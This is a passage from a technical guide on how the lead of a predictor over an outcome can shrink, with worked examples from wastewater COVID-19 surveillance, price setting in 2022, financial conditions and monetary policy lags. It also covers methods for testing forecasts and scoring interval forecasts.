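Both methods show the lead shrinking to about zero. The two intervals for the mean lead nearly overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain. The estimated lead shrank by 7.2 days, with an interval of about 2 to 12 days if the two estimates are independent and their errors roughly normal. The methods agree less well on the first wave. The transfer function's average of 10 days is barely inside the delay model's interval, and its peak at three days would suggest a much shorter lead. The average and peak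 differ because the weights are spread broadly, so no single number describes the lead well.

Xiao and colleagues got similar results when they moved the split to other dates, so their conclusion does not depend on 15 August. But this check does not show when the lead shrank. The delay model's simulated curves are scored by squared errors, which tend to be largest where the curves are high, so its result mostly compares the spring wave with the winter wave. Xiao and colleagues fitted the transfer function to logarithms, which gives the quiet summer more weight, but it also gives only one set of weights for each side of the split. The lead could have shrunk gradually, or at any time between the two waves.

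The paper is also unclear about how it dates cases. The text says that cases carry the date of the swab, but the figure captions describe the delay as running to the clinical report. If cases carry report dates, the 6.2 days include laboratory and reporting time, and faster reporting could explain part of the change. Xiao and colleagues attribute the change mainly to wider access to testing.

### Moving windows and tests for a break

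Splitting a series in two requires a reason to choose a date. Someone monitoring a predictor in real time doesn't know whether a change is coming, so they have to recompute the lead regularly over the most recent weeks. Scobie and colleagues used a 12-week window of this kind on US data from April 2022 to March 2023. For each state, they computed rank correlations between each indicator and hospital admissions at shifts of up to 35 days in either direction, then chose the shift with the highest average correlation for each indicator.

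| Indicator | Lead over hospital admissions |
|---|---|
| Emergency visits for COVID-19, share of all visits | 4 days |
| Share of tests that were positive | 4 days |
| Reported cases | 1 day |
| Share of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients | −3 days |
| Share of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients | −4 days |

Averaging over states and windows makes these figures steadier but hides any change during the year. To notice a shrinking lead, an analyst would plot the best shift, with its interval, for each window instead of averaging over windows. The figures also mix the timing of events with reporting delays, which Scobie and colleagues could not separate. They describe the lags as lower bounds for anyone using the data in real time.

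A window reacts slowly to a sudden change. Six weeks later, half the data in a 12-week window still predates the change, and the latest outcome figures may also be missing. A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer rises and falls, so its best shift varies more from one window to the next. Epidemic waves may be too short for any good compromise. A 12-week window fits entirely within a 90-day wave for only a week.

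The ratio of predictor to outcome is quicker to compute, and a change in it can be a sign that the relation between the two series has changed. In Massachusetts, the ratio of virus in sewage to reported cases fell about a hundredfold from its March 2020 level as testing expanded in April and May, then stayed fairly steady from July to November. That drop was a reason to re-estimate the lead well before the second wave. A stable ratio does not prove that the lead is stable, because when both series are flat, the ratio hardly changes even if the lead does.

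Testing for a break means asking whether two leads describe the data better than one. If the analyst has a candidate date from outside the data, such as a change in testing rules, the comparison is simple: fit one lead to the whole period, fit separate leads before and after the date, and see how much the errors fall. Without a candidate date, the analyst has to try every date except those near the ends and take the one with the largest improvement. Some date will always look good, so the improvement needs a tougher standard than usual. A block bootstrap can supply it:

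1. Fit a single lead to the whole period and keep the errors.
2. Draw blocks of errors and add them to the fitted values, which gives an artificial outcome with no break.
3. Search this artificial series for the best break date, and record the improvement.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The real series has a break at the 5% level if its improvement is larger than 95% of the recorded ones.

### Does a lost lead come back?

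The lead in Massachusetts shrank once during the 14-month study, but in northern Nevada it appeared to vanish, return and vanish again. Li, Haak and colleagues (*Temporal assessment of SARS-CoV-2 detection in wastewater*, 2024) sampled sewage daily at a plant near Reno and compared it with cases in four periods between July 2021 and May 2023. They tried leads of 0, 3, 7 and 10 days. The rank correlations below use seven-day averages of both series.

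| Period | No lead | 3 days | 7 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta wave, July–November 2021 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Omicron wave, November 2021–February 2022 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| After the Omicron wave, February–May 2022 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| After the state of emergency, May 2022–May 2023 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Li and colleagues concluded that sewage had no lead in the Delta wave, a significant lead in the Omicron wave and no identifiable lead in the months after it. They suggest that overloaded testing delayed the case reports during Omicron.

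The first two findings fit the table, but the researchers did not test whether cases came before sewage. The Delta correlation was highest at a lead of zero, the shortest they tried, so sewage may have trailed cases. They cite another study in which sewage trailed the share of positive tests.

The third finding is doubtful. In early 2022, the correlation rose steadily up to a lead of 10 days, the longest that Li and colleagues tried. By the Californian rule, this would count as a lead of 10 days or more. They based their finding on linear regressions, in which sewage explained only 1% of the variance in cases with no lead and 27% with a 10-day lead. The period also lasted less than three months, had few cases for much of it and coincided with the spread of unreported home tests. The data are too weak to show either that the lead disappeared or that it grew. In the last period, all four correlations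 are within 0.03 of one another, so by the same rule there is no clear lead, although Li and colleagues saw potential for early warning.

Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, studied a much longer series from Montpellier in southern France. They collected 345 samples from July 2020 to November 2025 and compared them with 15 health indicators, shifting the sewage series from 30 days ahead of each indicator to 15 days behind it. During the pandemic, sewage led hospital admissions by 8 to 12 days and deaths by up to 30 days. Sewage came first in 83% of the comparisons where the best shift was significant.

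The leads differed greatly between waves. In the first Omicron wave, sewage led the test positivity rate but lagged indicators based on symptoms alone, such as emergency procedures for suspected COVID-19. Yet Liabeuf and colleagues found no obvious difference in the leads before and after the end of the international emergency in May 2023, before and after Omicron, or before and after half the population had received a vaccine dose. Each of these periods covers several waves, so a lead that varies from wave to wave could easily average out to about the same value.

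The Montpellier study began sampling after the first wave, so it does not contradict the Massachusetts finding of a change between the first and second waves. The two studies do differ on the later period. In Montpellier, sewage led the test-based indicators by an average of 10 days, with a standard deviation of seven, while in Massachusetts it had no lead over cases from August 2020 onwards. Local testing may explain some of the difference. The methods also differ. Liabeuf and colleagues describe no step that removes the trend, and without that step most of the North Carolina sites gave no usable result.

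About a quarter of the best shifts in Montpellier were not significant. The researchers tested whether the correlation at the best shift could be due to chance, using a block bootstrap with 1,000 samples and a block length, between 5 and 30 days, chosen in a shorter trial run. This does not test the shift itself, because two series can be strongly related even when there is too little evidence to distinguish a lead of two days from one of twelve. Liabeuf and colleagues note that the curves were rather flat, so probably fewer than three quarters of the leads are well established.

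The lead also varied in French national data. Between August 2022 and November 2024, virus levels at 12 plants began to rise one to two weeks before emergency visits for COVID-19, with a longer lead in the wave of May and June 2024, according to *Wastewater-Based Epidemiological Surveillance in France*. Comparing the start of each rise instead of using a correlation avoids the problem of the shared trend, but it gives only one observation for each of the seven waves.

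### Where false leads come from

Besides mismatched dates and shared trends, several routine steps in preparing data can create a lead or exaggerate one.

A seven-day average that ends on the current day is centred three days earlier, so smoothing only the cases this way makes the predictor's lead look three days longer. Smoothing both series the same way cancels the effect. An average centred on each day causes no shift, but analysts can't compute it until three days later, which shortens the usable lead by three days. The detrending in North Carolina has the same limitation in real time because it uses observations from before and after each date.

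Liabeuf and colleagues had 345 samples for about 1,950 days, so they interpolated more than four fifths of their daily sewage values by drawing a smooth curve through the measured points. Such a curve does not favour a lead over a lag, but it makes neighbouring shifts look almost alike and suggests a one-day precision that weekly samples cannot give. Each interpolated value also depends on the next sample, so a forecaster would not have had it on the day it describes.

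Finalized figures are the right choice for dating events, but they hide the predictor's publication delay and so make its lead look more useful than it was. If the window ends today, the latest days still lack many cases, so the outcome appears to turn down too early and the lead appears to shrink. An analyst watching for a real loss of lead should leave out those days or correct them for late reports.

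**Levels and growth rates.** In Montpellier, the effective reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) generally moved before the sewage signal. Liabeuf and colleagues attribute this to the reproduction number being calculated afterwards from the previous week's data. A simpler explanation is that it measures how fast an epidemic is growing, and growth slows before the number of infections peaks. In a smooth wave that repeats every four months, the growth rate peaks about a month before the level. A growth rate will lead almost any level it is used to predict, whether or not it adds new information.

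**Choosing the best of many shifts.** The Montpellier analysis used 46 shifts for each indicator. The highest of the 46 correlations is never lower than the correlation at zero shift and is usually higher. Testing that correlation as if its shift were the only one tried overstates the evidence for a lead. The bootstrap interval described earlier allows for this if the analyst repeats the whole search in every bootstrap sample. The analyst can also choose the shift on one part of the data and check it on a later part.

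When the best shift is at the edge of the range tested, the true peak may lie outside that range. The 30-day lead over deaths in Montpellier, the 10-day lead in Nevada and the two-week lead in Ohio were all the longest that the researchers tried or reported, and in Östergötland the telephone calls nearly always had the shortest lag allowed. Widening the range is the obvious remedy, but if it is too wide the search can match one wave with the next, which is why Liabeuf and colleagues stopped at 15 days on one side.

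Even a well-measured lead shows only that the predictor moved first in the past. Liabeuf and colleagues likewise say that their own results are not true forecasting.

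## Finding out why the lead shrank

When a lead shrinks, a forecaster has to decide, based on the cause, whether to rebuild the model permanently or keep the old lag available in case it returns. Four causes explain most cases, and more than one can act at a time.

With *faster recording*, the outcome happens when it always did, but someone records it earlier. Wider testing probably had this effect in Massachusetts, where sewage data lost its lead over reported cases in 2020. With *shared recording*, a single event creates an entry in both series. For example, when hospitals test every patient on admission, a positive test has the same date as the admission. With *faster reaction*, the predictor still drives the outcome, but people or firms respond sooner to a large change than to a small one. With a *common shock*, an outside event affects both series at once, so the predictor need not move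 first.

| Cause | What else the forecaster should see | How to check | Will the old lead return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster recording | The predictor keeps its lead over other outcomes, such as deaths | Compare the predictor with an outcome whose recording did not change | Only if recording slows down again |
| Shared recording | Many individual lags of exactly zero, while the rest stay as long as before | Link the two records for each person or firm and drop the same-day pairs | Yes, in the remaining pairs |
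| Faster reaction | A shorter lag after large changes than after small ones, and more people or firms acting each month | Sort past episodes by size and count how often people or firms act | Yes, once changes are small, but the next large one will shorten it again |
| Common shock | A predictor that adds little to what current data on the outcome already show | Add current data on the outcome to the model | It depends on the next shock, and the lead may never have been reliable |

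Suppose an infection shows up in sewage on day 4, in a positive test on day 10 and, if the patient dies, in a death record on day 24. Sewage then leads tests by six days and deaths by 20. If wider testing moves the positive test to day 4, sewage no longer leads tests but still leads deaths by 20 days. If the disease had instead started to progress faster, both leads would have shrunk. Earlier testing helps anyone who forecasts deaths from tests, because tests now lead deaths by 20 days instead of 14.

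Checking for shared recording requires individual records, because an average can hide it. If 60% of the pairs have a lag of zero and 40% have a lag of ten days, the average is four days, although no pair has that lag. An analyst who saw only the average could conclude that the lag had shortened for every pair. Dropping the same-day pairs restores the ten-day lag but leaves fewer cases to forecast from.

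Faster reactions and common shocks change the events themselves, and they are harder to tell apart. If firms or people are reacting faster, the predictor still moves first, and daily or monthly data may show a short lead that doesn't appear in quarterly data. Consumer prices in 2022 are a well-documented case of faster reaction. Financial conditions around US recessions are a good place to look for a common shock.

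### Costs and consumer prices in 2022

A rise in costs takes time to reach consumers because firms do not change their prices every day. Economists model this delay in two ways. In a *time-dependent* model, firms change prices on a schedule, or at random moments unrelated to their costs. In the best-known version, by Guillermo Calvo, every firm has the same chance of changing its price in any month. In a *state-dependent* model, a firm is more likely to change its price the further that price has drifted from the most profitable one.

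Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2023), in *Large Shocks Travel Fast*, used the energy shock of 2022 to compare the two. Their data are daily food and drink prices scraped from retailers' websites in the United States and six European countries between January 2019 and July 2023. Leaving out temporary sales, they found that the average product changed price 1.9 times a year in 2019–21 and 4.3 times a year in 2022–23. A monthly survey by the French central bank shows a similar jump among manufacturing and service firms.

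Their explanation rests on the price gap, which compares a firm's current price with its most profitable one:

*x* = log(current price) − log(most profitable price)

Λ(*x*) is the rate at which firms with a gap of *x* change their prices, and its average over all firms is the number of price changes per year. In the Calvo model, Λ is the same at every gap, so changes in costs don't affect the number of price changes. In the model of Cavallo and colleagues, Λ is lowest near the gap that firms choose when they set a new price, and rises on both sides of it. A 20% rise in costs lowers every firm's gap by about 20 points at once. This leaves most firms at gaps where Λ is high, so the number of price changes jumps.

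They estimated how steeply Λ rises from price changes made before 2022. If firms change prices at random moments, many changes are tiny, because many firms happen to be close to the right price at the time. If firms wait until a change is worth the trouble, tiny changes are rare. The two cases can be distinguished by the kurtosis of the price changes, a statistic that is high when a distribution mixes many small values with a few very large ones. It is 6 in the Calvo model, 1 in a model where firms act only when the gap between their price and the right one reaches a fixed threshold, and 2.3 in the data.

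With these settings, a simulated cost rise of about 20% brought the number of price changes close to the 4.3 a year that retailers actually made. The model was not fitted to the 2022 data, which makes the match more convincing. But the match depends on the size of the simulated shock, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect.

A simple calculation shows what the jump does to the lag. Suppose that products change price at random moments, *N* times a year on average, and that the first change passes on the whole rise in costs. After *t* years, the share of the rise that has reached consumers is

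1 − e^(−*N* × *t*)

| Time since the rise in costs | 1.9 price changes a year | 4.3 price changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 30% |
| 3 months | 38% | 66% |
| 6 months | 61% | 88% |
| 12 months | 85% | 99% |

Half of the rise reaches consumers after 4.4 months at the old rate and after 1.9 months at the new one. If we take this halfway point as the lead of costs over prices, a cost series published with a half-month delay has a usable lead of 3.9 months at the old rate and 1.4 months at the new one.

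If a forecaster keeps the old rate, the forecast errors also change direction. The forecasts of inflation are too low for the first four months and too high after that, because prices that the forecaster expects to rise have already risen. Cavallo and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their model with a Calvo model after a large shock. The reversal helps to identify a shorter lag, because the forecasts would have been too low throughout if firms had passed on a larger share of their costs at the usual speed.

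The calculation overstates the change in one respect, because it keeps the higher rate permanently, while in the model the rate falls back as firms catch up. The model, however, passes costs on to consumers faster than firms do in the data. Cavallo and colleagues suggest slowing this by adding firms' reluctance to set prices far from their competitors'. In a 2024 revision, they let the rest of the economy respond to the shock, which changed the results only slightly.

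The lag also depends on whether costs rise or fall. A price that is too low costs a firm more than one that is too high, because the firm sells many units at little or no profit. In the model, prices therefore respond more slowly to a 20% fall in costs than to a 20% rise, though still faster than in a Calvo model. A forecaster who measured the lag while costs were rising in 2022 would have expected inflation to fall sooner than it did.

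### Price setting after the surge

Euro area data suggest that most of the change was temporary. In *Consumer Price Stickiness in the Euro Area During an Inflation Surge*, Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues (2026) analysed about 190 million individual prices, excluding energy, that statistical offices in nine countries collected for their consumer price indices from 2010 to 2024.

| Period | Share of prices that changed each month | Time until half of prices have changed, at that rate |
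|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 8.2% | 8.1 months |
| Average for 2022 | 12.0% | 5.4 months |
| Peak, January 2023 | 15.7% | 4.1 months |

The last column is calculated on the same assumption of random timing. It shows a smaller change for 2022 than the food data do, partly because the euro-area figures include services, whose prices change less often.

Gautier and colleagues found several signs that firms were reacting faster. Firms raised prices more often, but the average size of an increase hardly changed. The frequency of price changes rose more for products that depend more on imported energy. Prices were more likely to change the further they were from their estimated best level. In a simulation where firms changed prices at their usual frequency, inflation peaked almost one percentage point lower. By the end of 2024, the frequency was close to its old level for food and goods but still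 higher than before for services.

Evidence from the United Kingdom makes a full return less certain. In *State- and time-dependent pricing* (2026), Bunn, Bloom and colleagues asked firms whether they mostly change prices in response to events, such as a change in costs, or at fixed intervals. They used the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey that the Bank of England runs with two universities. The share that mostly responded to events was 58% in early 2023, 50% in early 2025 and 54% in autumn 2025. It was 44% for 2019, but firms gave that answer from memory years later, so the rise since 2019 is less certain than the movements since 2023.

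In a 2024 experiment within the survey, the researchers also asked firms how they would change their prices within a year if their costs rose or fell by a given amount. Firms that respond to events said they would pass on more of a cost increase than other firms. The difference was small for a 5% change and clear only for large changes, which *Why inflation may respond faster to big shocks* (Bunn, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) defines as 10% to 20%.

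Answers about a single year cannot show whether these firms pass on costs sooner or pass on more in the end. In the survey's data on actual prices, firms that respond to events raised prices sooner after disruptions to oil and gas supplies, but firms that reprice at fixed intervals caught up after about six quarters. The difference is therefore mainly in timing.

The British and euro-area findings are compatible if firms have become readier to respond to large shocks but have faced fewer of them. Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Cost-Price Dynamics in Normal Times and during Inflation Surges*, similarly found that the frequency of price changes was roughly constant in normal times, as in the Calvo model, while large shocks raised the pass-through of costs more than in proportion to their size.

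A forecaster of consumer prices should therefore keep two lags and choose between them based on the size of the latest change in costs. The British experiment suggests the dividing line is above 5%. The share of prices that change each month is a useful second signal, but it comes from the same price collection as the inflation figure, so it may arrive too late to help with the first months of a surge.

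### Financial conditions and economic growth

"Financial conditions" means how cheaply and easily firms and households can borrow. The usual measures include credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay compared with safe ones), the volatility of share prices and the amount of debt. In *Monetary Policy and Financial Conditions*, Adrian, Duarte and colleagues report that loose financial conditions forecast high output growth and low volatility up to six quarters ahead, in different countries and periods.

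In a 2019 paper, Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone found that when US financial conditions tighten, the worst plausible growth rates fall sharply while the best ones barely move. Institutions such as the International Monetary Fund now monitor *growth at risk*, the growth rate that the economy has a 5% chance of falling below.

That warning gives governments time to act if it comes well before a recession, but it helps only with a nowcast if markets and output react to the same bad news at the same time.

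Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl (2020), in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*, tested the timing by repeating the US forecasts quarter by quarter from 1993 to 2015, using only the data for earlier quarters. Their main predictor was the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which combines 105 financial series and jumps at roughly the same time as output falls. The forecast of average growth in the worst 5% of cases dropped sharply only in the first quarter of 2009, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

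Adding the index to a model based on past GDP improved the forecasts outside recessions, but not during them. Plagborg-Møller (2019) notes in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper by Reichlin and colleagues, that a figure in the 2019 study already showed this, although the study did not emphasize it. An indicator that improves forecasts mainly in good times may score well on average but still give poor warning of recessions.

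Debt behaved differently from spreads. The index has a component for the debt of households and non-financial firms, which builds up slowly over years. Reichlin and colleagues found that this component gave good forecasts four quarters ahead between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, and poor ones the rest of the time. Their test period included only two US recessions, in 2001 and 2007–09, and debt gave early warning of only the second.

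### Testing for a common shock

To check for a common shock, a forecaster can test how much the predictor improves the forecast once the model includes the current state of the economy. Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues did this in *When Is Growth at Risk?* with a large set of monthly US series. They extracted a *global factor*, the movement shared by financial and other economic series, and a *financial factor*, the movement shared only by the financial series and unrelated to the global factor. They forecast GDP growth from 1984 to 2019 with and without the financial factor. Including it made almost no difference one quarter ahead and gave at most a very small improvement four quarters ahead.

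Financial data could still help a nowcast, because they come out earlier:

| US data | Approximate delay after the end of the month |
|---|---|
| Share prices, interest rates and spreads | 1 day |
| Surveys of purchasing managers | 1 day |
| Employment | 5 days |
| Industrial production | 16 days |
| Consumer spending | 30 days |

In nowcasts from 2005 to 2019, this head start reduced the errors only slightly. One reason is that the business surveys come out almost as early and move closely with output. The lockdowns of 2020 were an exception, because for a few weeks no other monthly data covered them.

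Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also searched for useful predictors in 13 countries and found no consistent role for either spreads or credit. But the international data lacked corporate bond spreads, and in the richer US data one such spread helped forecast average growth a quarter ahead. The result is therefore weakest for corporate bond spreads, which have the best record of any kind of spread.

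Mark Gertler, in a comment published with the paper by Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, points out that their method leaves open how much financial conditions matter for the economy. In most theories, banks and the rest of the economy weaken each other at the same time, and the method assigns any such effect to the global factor rather than the financial one. This objection is important for explaining what causes recessions, but it makes little difference to the forecast horizon, because a cause that acts within the quarter gives no warning a quarter ahead.

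Gertler also reports that, on average, credit starts to boom about three years before a financial crisis, while spreads start to rise only about a year before it and peak just afterwards. Credit has the longer lead but predicts crises poorly. After two years of above-average credit growth, a crisis followed in 4.9% of cases, compared with 2.8% otherwise.

*Nowcasting Recession Risk* (Furno and Giannone, 2024) is a later reply from the side of the 2019 paper, which Giannone co-wrote. It estimates the risk of recession each month for the United States and the euro area, using economic and financial data available on the first business day of the next month. Furno and Giannone argue that financial conditions help to predict downturns and also to distinguish a downturn from an expansion while it is happening. This second use does not require financial conditions to lead the economy.

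Their view still conflicts with the finding that financial data barely improve a nowcast, but Furno and Giannone estimate whether the economy is in a recession, while Plagborg-Møller and colleagues estimate GDP growth. An index that jumps in recessions and otherwise changes little could help identify recessions without making the growth estimate much more accurate.

For spreads, a common shock fits the evidence better than a lead that existed and later disappeared. The forecasts also missed the start of the 2008 recession, so there is little reason to expect a long lead to return in calmer times. Before concluding that a predictor has lost its lead, a forecaster should check that it had one in earlier downturns, using only data available at the time.

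### Does monetary policy now work faster?

Central banks raise interest rates to reduce inflation, but the effect takes time. When the US Federal Reserve raised rates quickly in 2022, economists disagreed about how long inflation would take to respond. In *Have Lags in Monetary Policy Transmission Shortened?*, a bulletin from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Doh and Foerster (2022) argued that the lag had become much shorter since 2009.

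Since 2009 the Federal Reserve has often announced its plans in advance and has bought or sold large amounts of bonds, so borrowing costs can rise before the official interest rate does. By February 2022, a month before the first official increase, a *proxy rate* based on market interest rates and spreads had already risen to about 2%, while the official target was still between 0 and 0.25%. A lag measured from the official rate therefore looks too short, even if inflation responds to borrowing costs as it did before.

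Doh and Foerster therefore used the proxy rate. They fitted a small statistical model of inflation, unemployment and the proxy rate to quarterly data, once for the years before 2009 and once for the years after, and traced the effects of an unexpected rise of one percentage point in the proxy rate. The largest effect on inflation came after more than 12 quarters in the earlier period, but after only four in the later one. The change in dating cannot be the whole explanation, then, and they suggest that prices may react sooner because announcements signal more lasting changes in policy. If so, the shorter lag should last as long as the Federal Reserve keeps making such announcements.

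The estimate for the period after 2009 is very uncertain, especially beyond eight quarters, and Doh and Foerster found no significant change in the response of unemployment. They had less than 14 years of data for that period, which is less than five times the length of a three-year response. Their interval describes the size of the effect in each quarter, not when the effect peaks. As with the flat correlation curves for sewage, a peak at four quarters may be hard to distinguish from one at eight. The inflation surge of 2021–22 probably influences the result strongly, because inflation moved far more in those two years than in the decade before.

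Arnaut and Bengali (2024) found long lags in their San Francisco Fed article, *How Quickly Do Prices Respond to Monetary Policy?* They measured policy surprises as the part of each rate change that the Federal Reserve's own economic forecasts do not explain. They then compared the expected path of prices with and without such a surprise for each of the 136 categories of goods and services in a US price index.

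| Effect of a one-point rise in the official rate | All prices | Most responsive half of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Prices start to fall from month to month | After about 18 months | After a little over a year |
| Prices are lower than they would have been without the rise | After a little over 24 months | After about 18 months |

By this timetable, the increases that began in March 2022 started to lower prices only in mid-2023. But inflation in the most responsive categories had been falling since mid-2022. Arnaut and Bengali conclude that this early decline may have come too soon for policy to have caused it and probably had more to do with other economic conditions.

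The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Arnaut and Bengali estimate one typical response instead of comparing periods, so their lags could be an average of longer and shorter ones. They also measure lags from changes in the official rate, whereas Doh and Foerster date the latest tightening from March 2021. Counting from that date, mid-2022 is about 15 months in, roughly when the most responsive prices usually start to fall. The early decline could therefore fit an unchanged lag measured from an earlier date. It could also reflect the end of the shocks that had pushed prices up, and one episode is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

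Faster price setting might also have shortened the lag. Gautier and colleagues argue that inflation responds more to monetary policy when firms change prices more often. This could explain a shorter lag in 2022, but not one that began in 2009, because the frequency of price changes in the euro area was low and stable throughout the 2010s.

Forecasters can correct the starting date of the lag more easily than its length. If they measure policy by market borrowing costs instead of the official rate, they recover any warning that comes from announcements, whatever the true lag is. The evidence for a four-quarter lag is too weak to replace the longer estimates, so a forecast of inflation a year ahead should allow for the possibility that most of the effect of a recent rate rise is still to come.

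## Testing whether the predictor still improves a forecast

A predictor that leads the outcome may still not improve a forecast based on the outcome's own history. Between June 2022 and the end of 2023, the amount of coronavirus in German sewage led COVID-19 hospitalizations by up to eight days, with a correlation of up to 0.86. In *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025) forecast hospitalizations seven days ahead with several kinds of model. Adding the sewage data did not significantly improve the forecasts, and the most accurate model, with an average error of 4.76%, did not use them. This is likely in part because the outcome was a seven-day average, which changes slowly, so its past values already predict the next week well.

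A forecaster who has measured a lead, or noticed that it has shrunk, still has to compare forecasts made with and without the predictor.

### How the test works

1. Build a model that forecasts the outcome from its own past values.
2. Build the same model again with past values of the predictor added.
3. Choose the details of both models, such as the number of lags, using one period.
4. Score both models on a later period that played no part in the choice.
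5. At every forecast origin, give both models only the data vintage of that day.
6. Compare the scores separately for each horizon, and for times when the outcome is rising, falling or flat.

The model without the predictor serves as the baseline for calculating skill.

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, ran an unusually clean version of this test. They forecast COVID-19 case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020. For a forecast *a* days ahead, the model with the predictor was

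case rate on day *t* + *a* = constant + weighted case rates on days *t*, *t* − 7 and *t* − 14 + weighted indicator values on the same three days

The models with and without the predictor were both simple, so there was little to choose in advance, and both were refitted every day on the latest 21 days of data. The predictors tested were three measures from medical insurance claims, a survey asking people whether they knew someone sick nearby, and Google searches for loss of smell or taste.

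Four of the five indicators reduced the average error, and the gains generally shrank as the horizon grew. The gains disappeared when the researchers replaced the indicators with random noise, so they did not come merely from adding terms to the model. But even the best models beat a forecast that repeated the latest value by only about 20%, and by about 10% at the longest horizons.

The results are less encouraging when split by phase. The indicators helped mostly when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, the indicators led them less clearly, and the claims data often made forecasts worse. Only the Google searches improved forecasts on average during rises, and the researchers could not test them on the data forecasters had at the time. Google began publishing the series in September 2020, with a delay of at least a week, but the test treated each value as available on the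 day it described.

McDonald and colleagues repeated the test with finalized data, which made the scores look up to 10% better and changed the ranking. Two of the claims measures, which track the same thing, did about equally well on finalized data, but on real vintages one was clearly worse because its early figures needed larger revisions.

Google Trends, the public tool for search volumes, calculates its figures from a small sample of searches, and the sample changes between downloads. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded the Brazilian series for "GDP Growth" three times and found a correlation of only 0.496 between two of them. The correlation between two averages of seven downloads each was 0.92. Anyone testing a search-based predictor should average several downloads and save them the same day.

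### COVID-19 cases and hospital admissions in two states

Case counts are an obvious predictor of hospital admissions, since people usually fall ill before they need a hospital. Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, tested them in Massachusetts and California with data from October 2020 to July 2022. Both states published cases by *report date*, the day a case entered the public count, and by *test date*. In Massachusetts the test date is the day of the test, but in California it is the earliest date on record for the case, which may be the day symptoms began.

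Every Monday, the researchers' models forecast admissions for each of the next 28 days. One version used only past admissions, and the others added cases by report date or by test date. For each type of data, the researchers tried 56 specifications, which differed in their daily and weekly lags and in whether they used levels or changes. They kept the specification that did best on forecasts made between 7 December 2020 and 7 June 2021, then scored it on forecasts made on the 51 Mondays from 14 June 2021 to 30 May 2022, a period that included the Delta and Omicron waves.

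Cases by test date correlated best with admissions at a lead of three days in Massachusetts (0.87) and four days in California (0.81). Cases by report date correlated best with no shift in both states, except that the California series compiled by Johns Hopkins University trailed admissions by a day. Correlations varied little with the shift, staying above about 0.75 at nearly every shift of up to a week in either direction. The order in which cases and admissions rose also changed from wave to wave. In Massachusetts, admissions rose after cases in spring 2021 but before them in summer 2022.

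Even cases by test date would have had no usable lead in real time, because the latest three days of counts in Massachusetts and the latest seven in California were typically incomplete. Subtracting those days as a publication delay leaves a lead of zero in Massachusetts and −3 days in California.

### Scoring a forecast that gives a range

Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability, such as 10% or 90%. Two quantiles at equal distances from the middle form an interval. Reich and colleagues, like McDonald and colleagues, scored the forecasts with the *weighted interval score*, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain in detail. For an 80% interval from *l* to *u*,

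interval score = (*u* − *l*) + 10 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability that the interval leaves out, which is 0.2 here. For a 98% interval it is 100, so outcomes that fall outside it are heavily penalized. A very wide interval is also penalized for its width.

The weighted interval score combines the error of the median with the scores of all the intervals. If *K* is the number of intervals and interval *k* leaves out a probability of *α*ₖ,

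weighted interval score = [½ × |outcome − median| + the sum of (*α*ₖ ÷ 2) × (interval score *k*)] ÷ (*K* + ½)

The score is roughly the distance between the forecast and the outcome, in the outcome's own units, and lower is better. For a forecast that gives a single number, it equals the absolute error. Because the score is in patients rather than percentages, a few weeks at the peak of a large wave can outweigh many quiet weeks.

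### No consistent gain from case data

The table shows the skill of the models that used case data, calculated from their average weighted interval scores. The baseline is the best model that used only past admissions.

| Data added to past admissions | California, period of choice | California, later period | Massachusetts, period of choice | Massachusetts, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases by test date | 16% | −9% | 12% | −11% |
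| Cases by report date (Johns Hopkins) | 9% | 0% | 5% | 9% |
| Cases by report date (state health department) | 8% | −7% | not tested | not tested |

The model with test-date cases ranked first among all 224 candidates in California and all 168 in Massachusetts during the period used to select models. In the later period, it was the worst of the selected models in both states.

In Massachusetts, the same specification performed best with and without test-date cases, so the 11% loss there comes from adding the cases, not from changing the model. The other comparisons combine the two effects. The only clear gain in the later period was 9%, from adding report-date cases in Massachusetts, and there was no similar gain in California.

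Differences of this size may not mean much. The two report-date series for California had almost identical weekly averages, yet their scores differ by 7%, largely because of one forecast in early January 2022. The Diebold-Mariano test is the usual way to check whether two forecasts differ in average accuracy, but Bracher and colleagues note that it has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that cover several places or horizons at once. Each Monday's 28 forecasts also overlap with those of the following three Mondays, so the 51 Mondays provide much less evidence than 51 independent forecast dates would.

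### Two moments in the epidemic

Reich and colleagues examined two forecast origins closely. On 12 July 2021, California was at the start of its Delta wave. On 3 January 2022, Massachusetts was ten days from the peak of its Omicron wave. The table shows the forecasts for 28 days later, with the 80% interval in brackets. The scores use only the median and that interval in the formula above, so they are simpler than the full score.

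| Model | California, 9 August 2021 | Score | Massachusetts, 31 January 2022 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past admissions only | 458 (174–989) | 227 | 441 (258–703) | 151 |
| With cases by report date | 319 (156–633) | 479 | 433 (268–691) | 153 |
| With cases by test date | 699 (358–1,313) | 156 | 1,559 (1,032–2,423) | 1,102 |
| Actual admissions | 976 | | 198 | |

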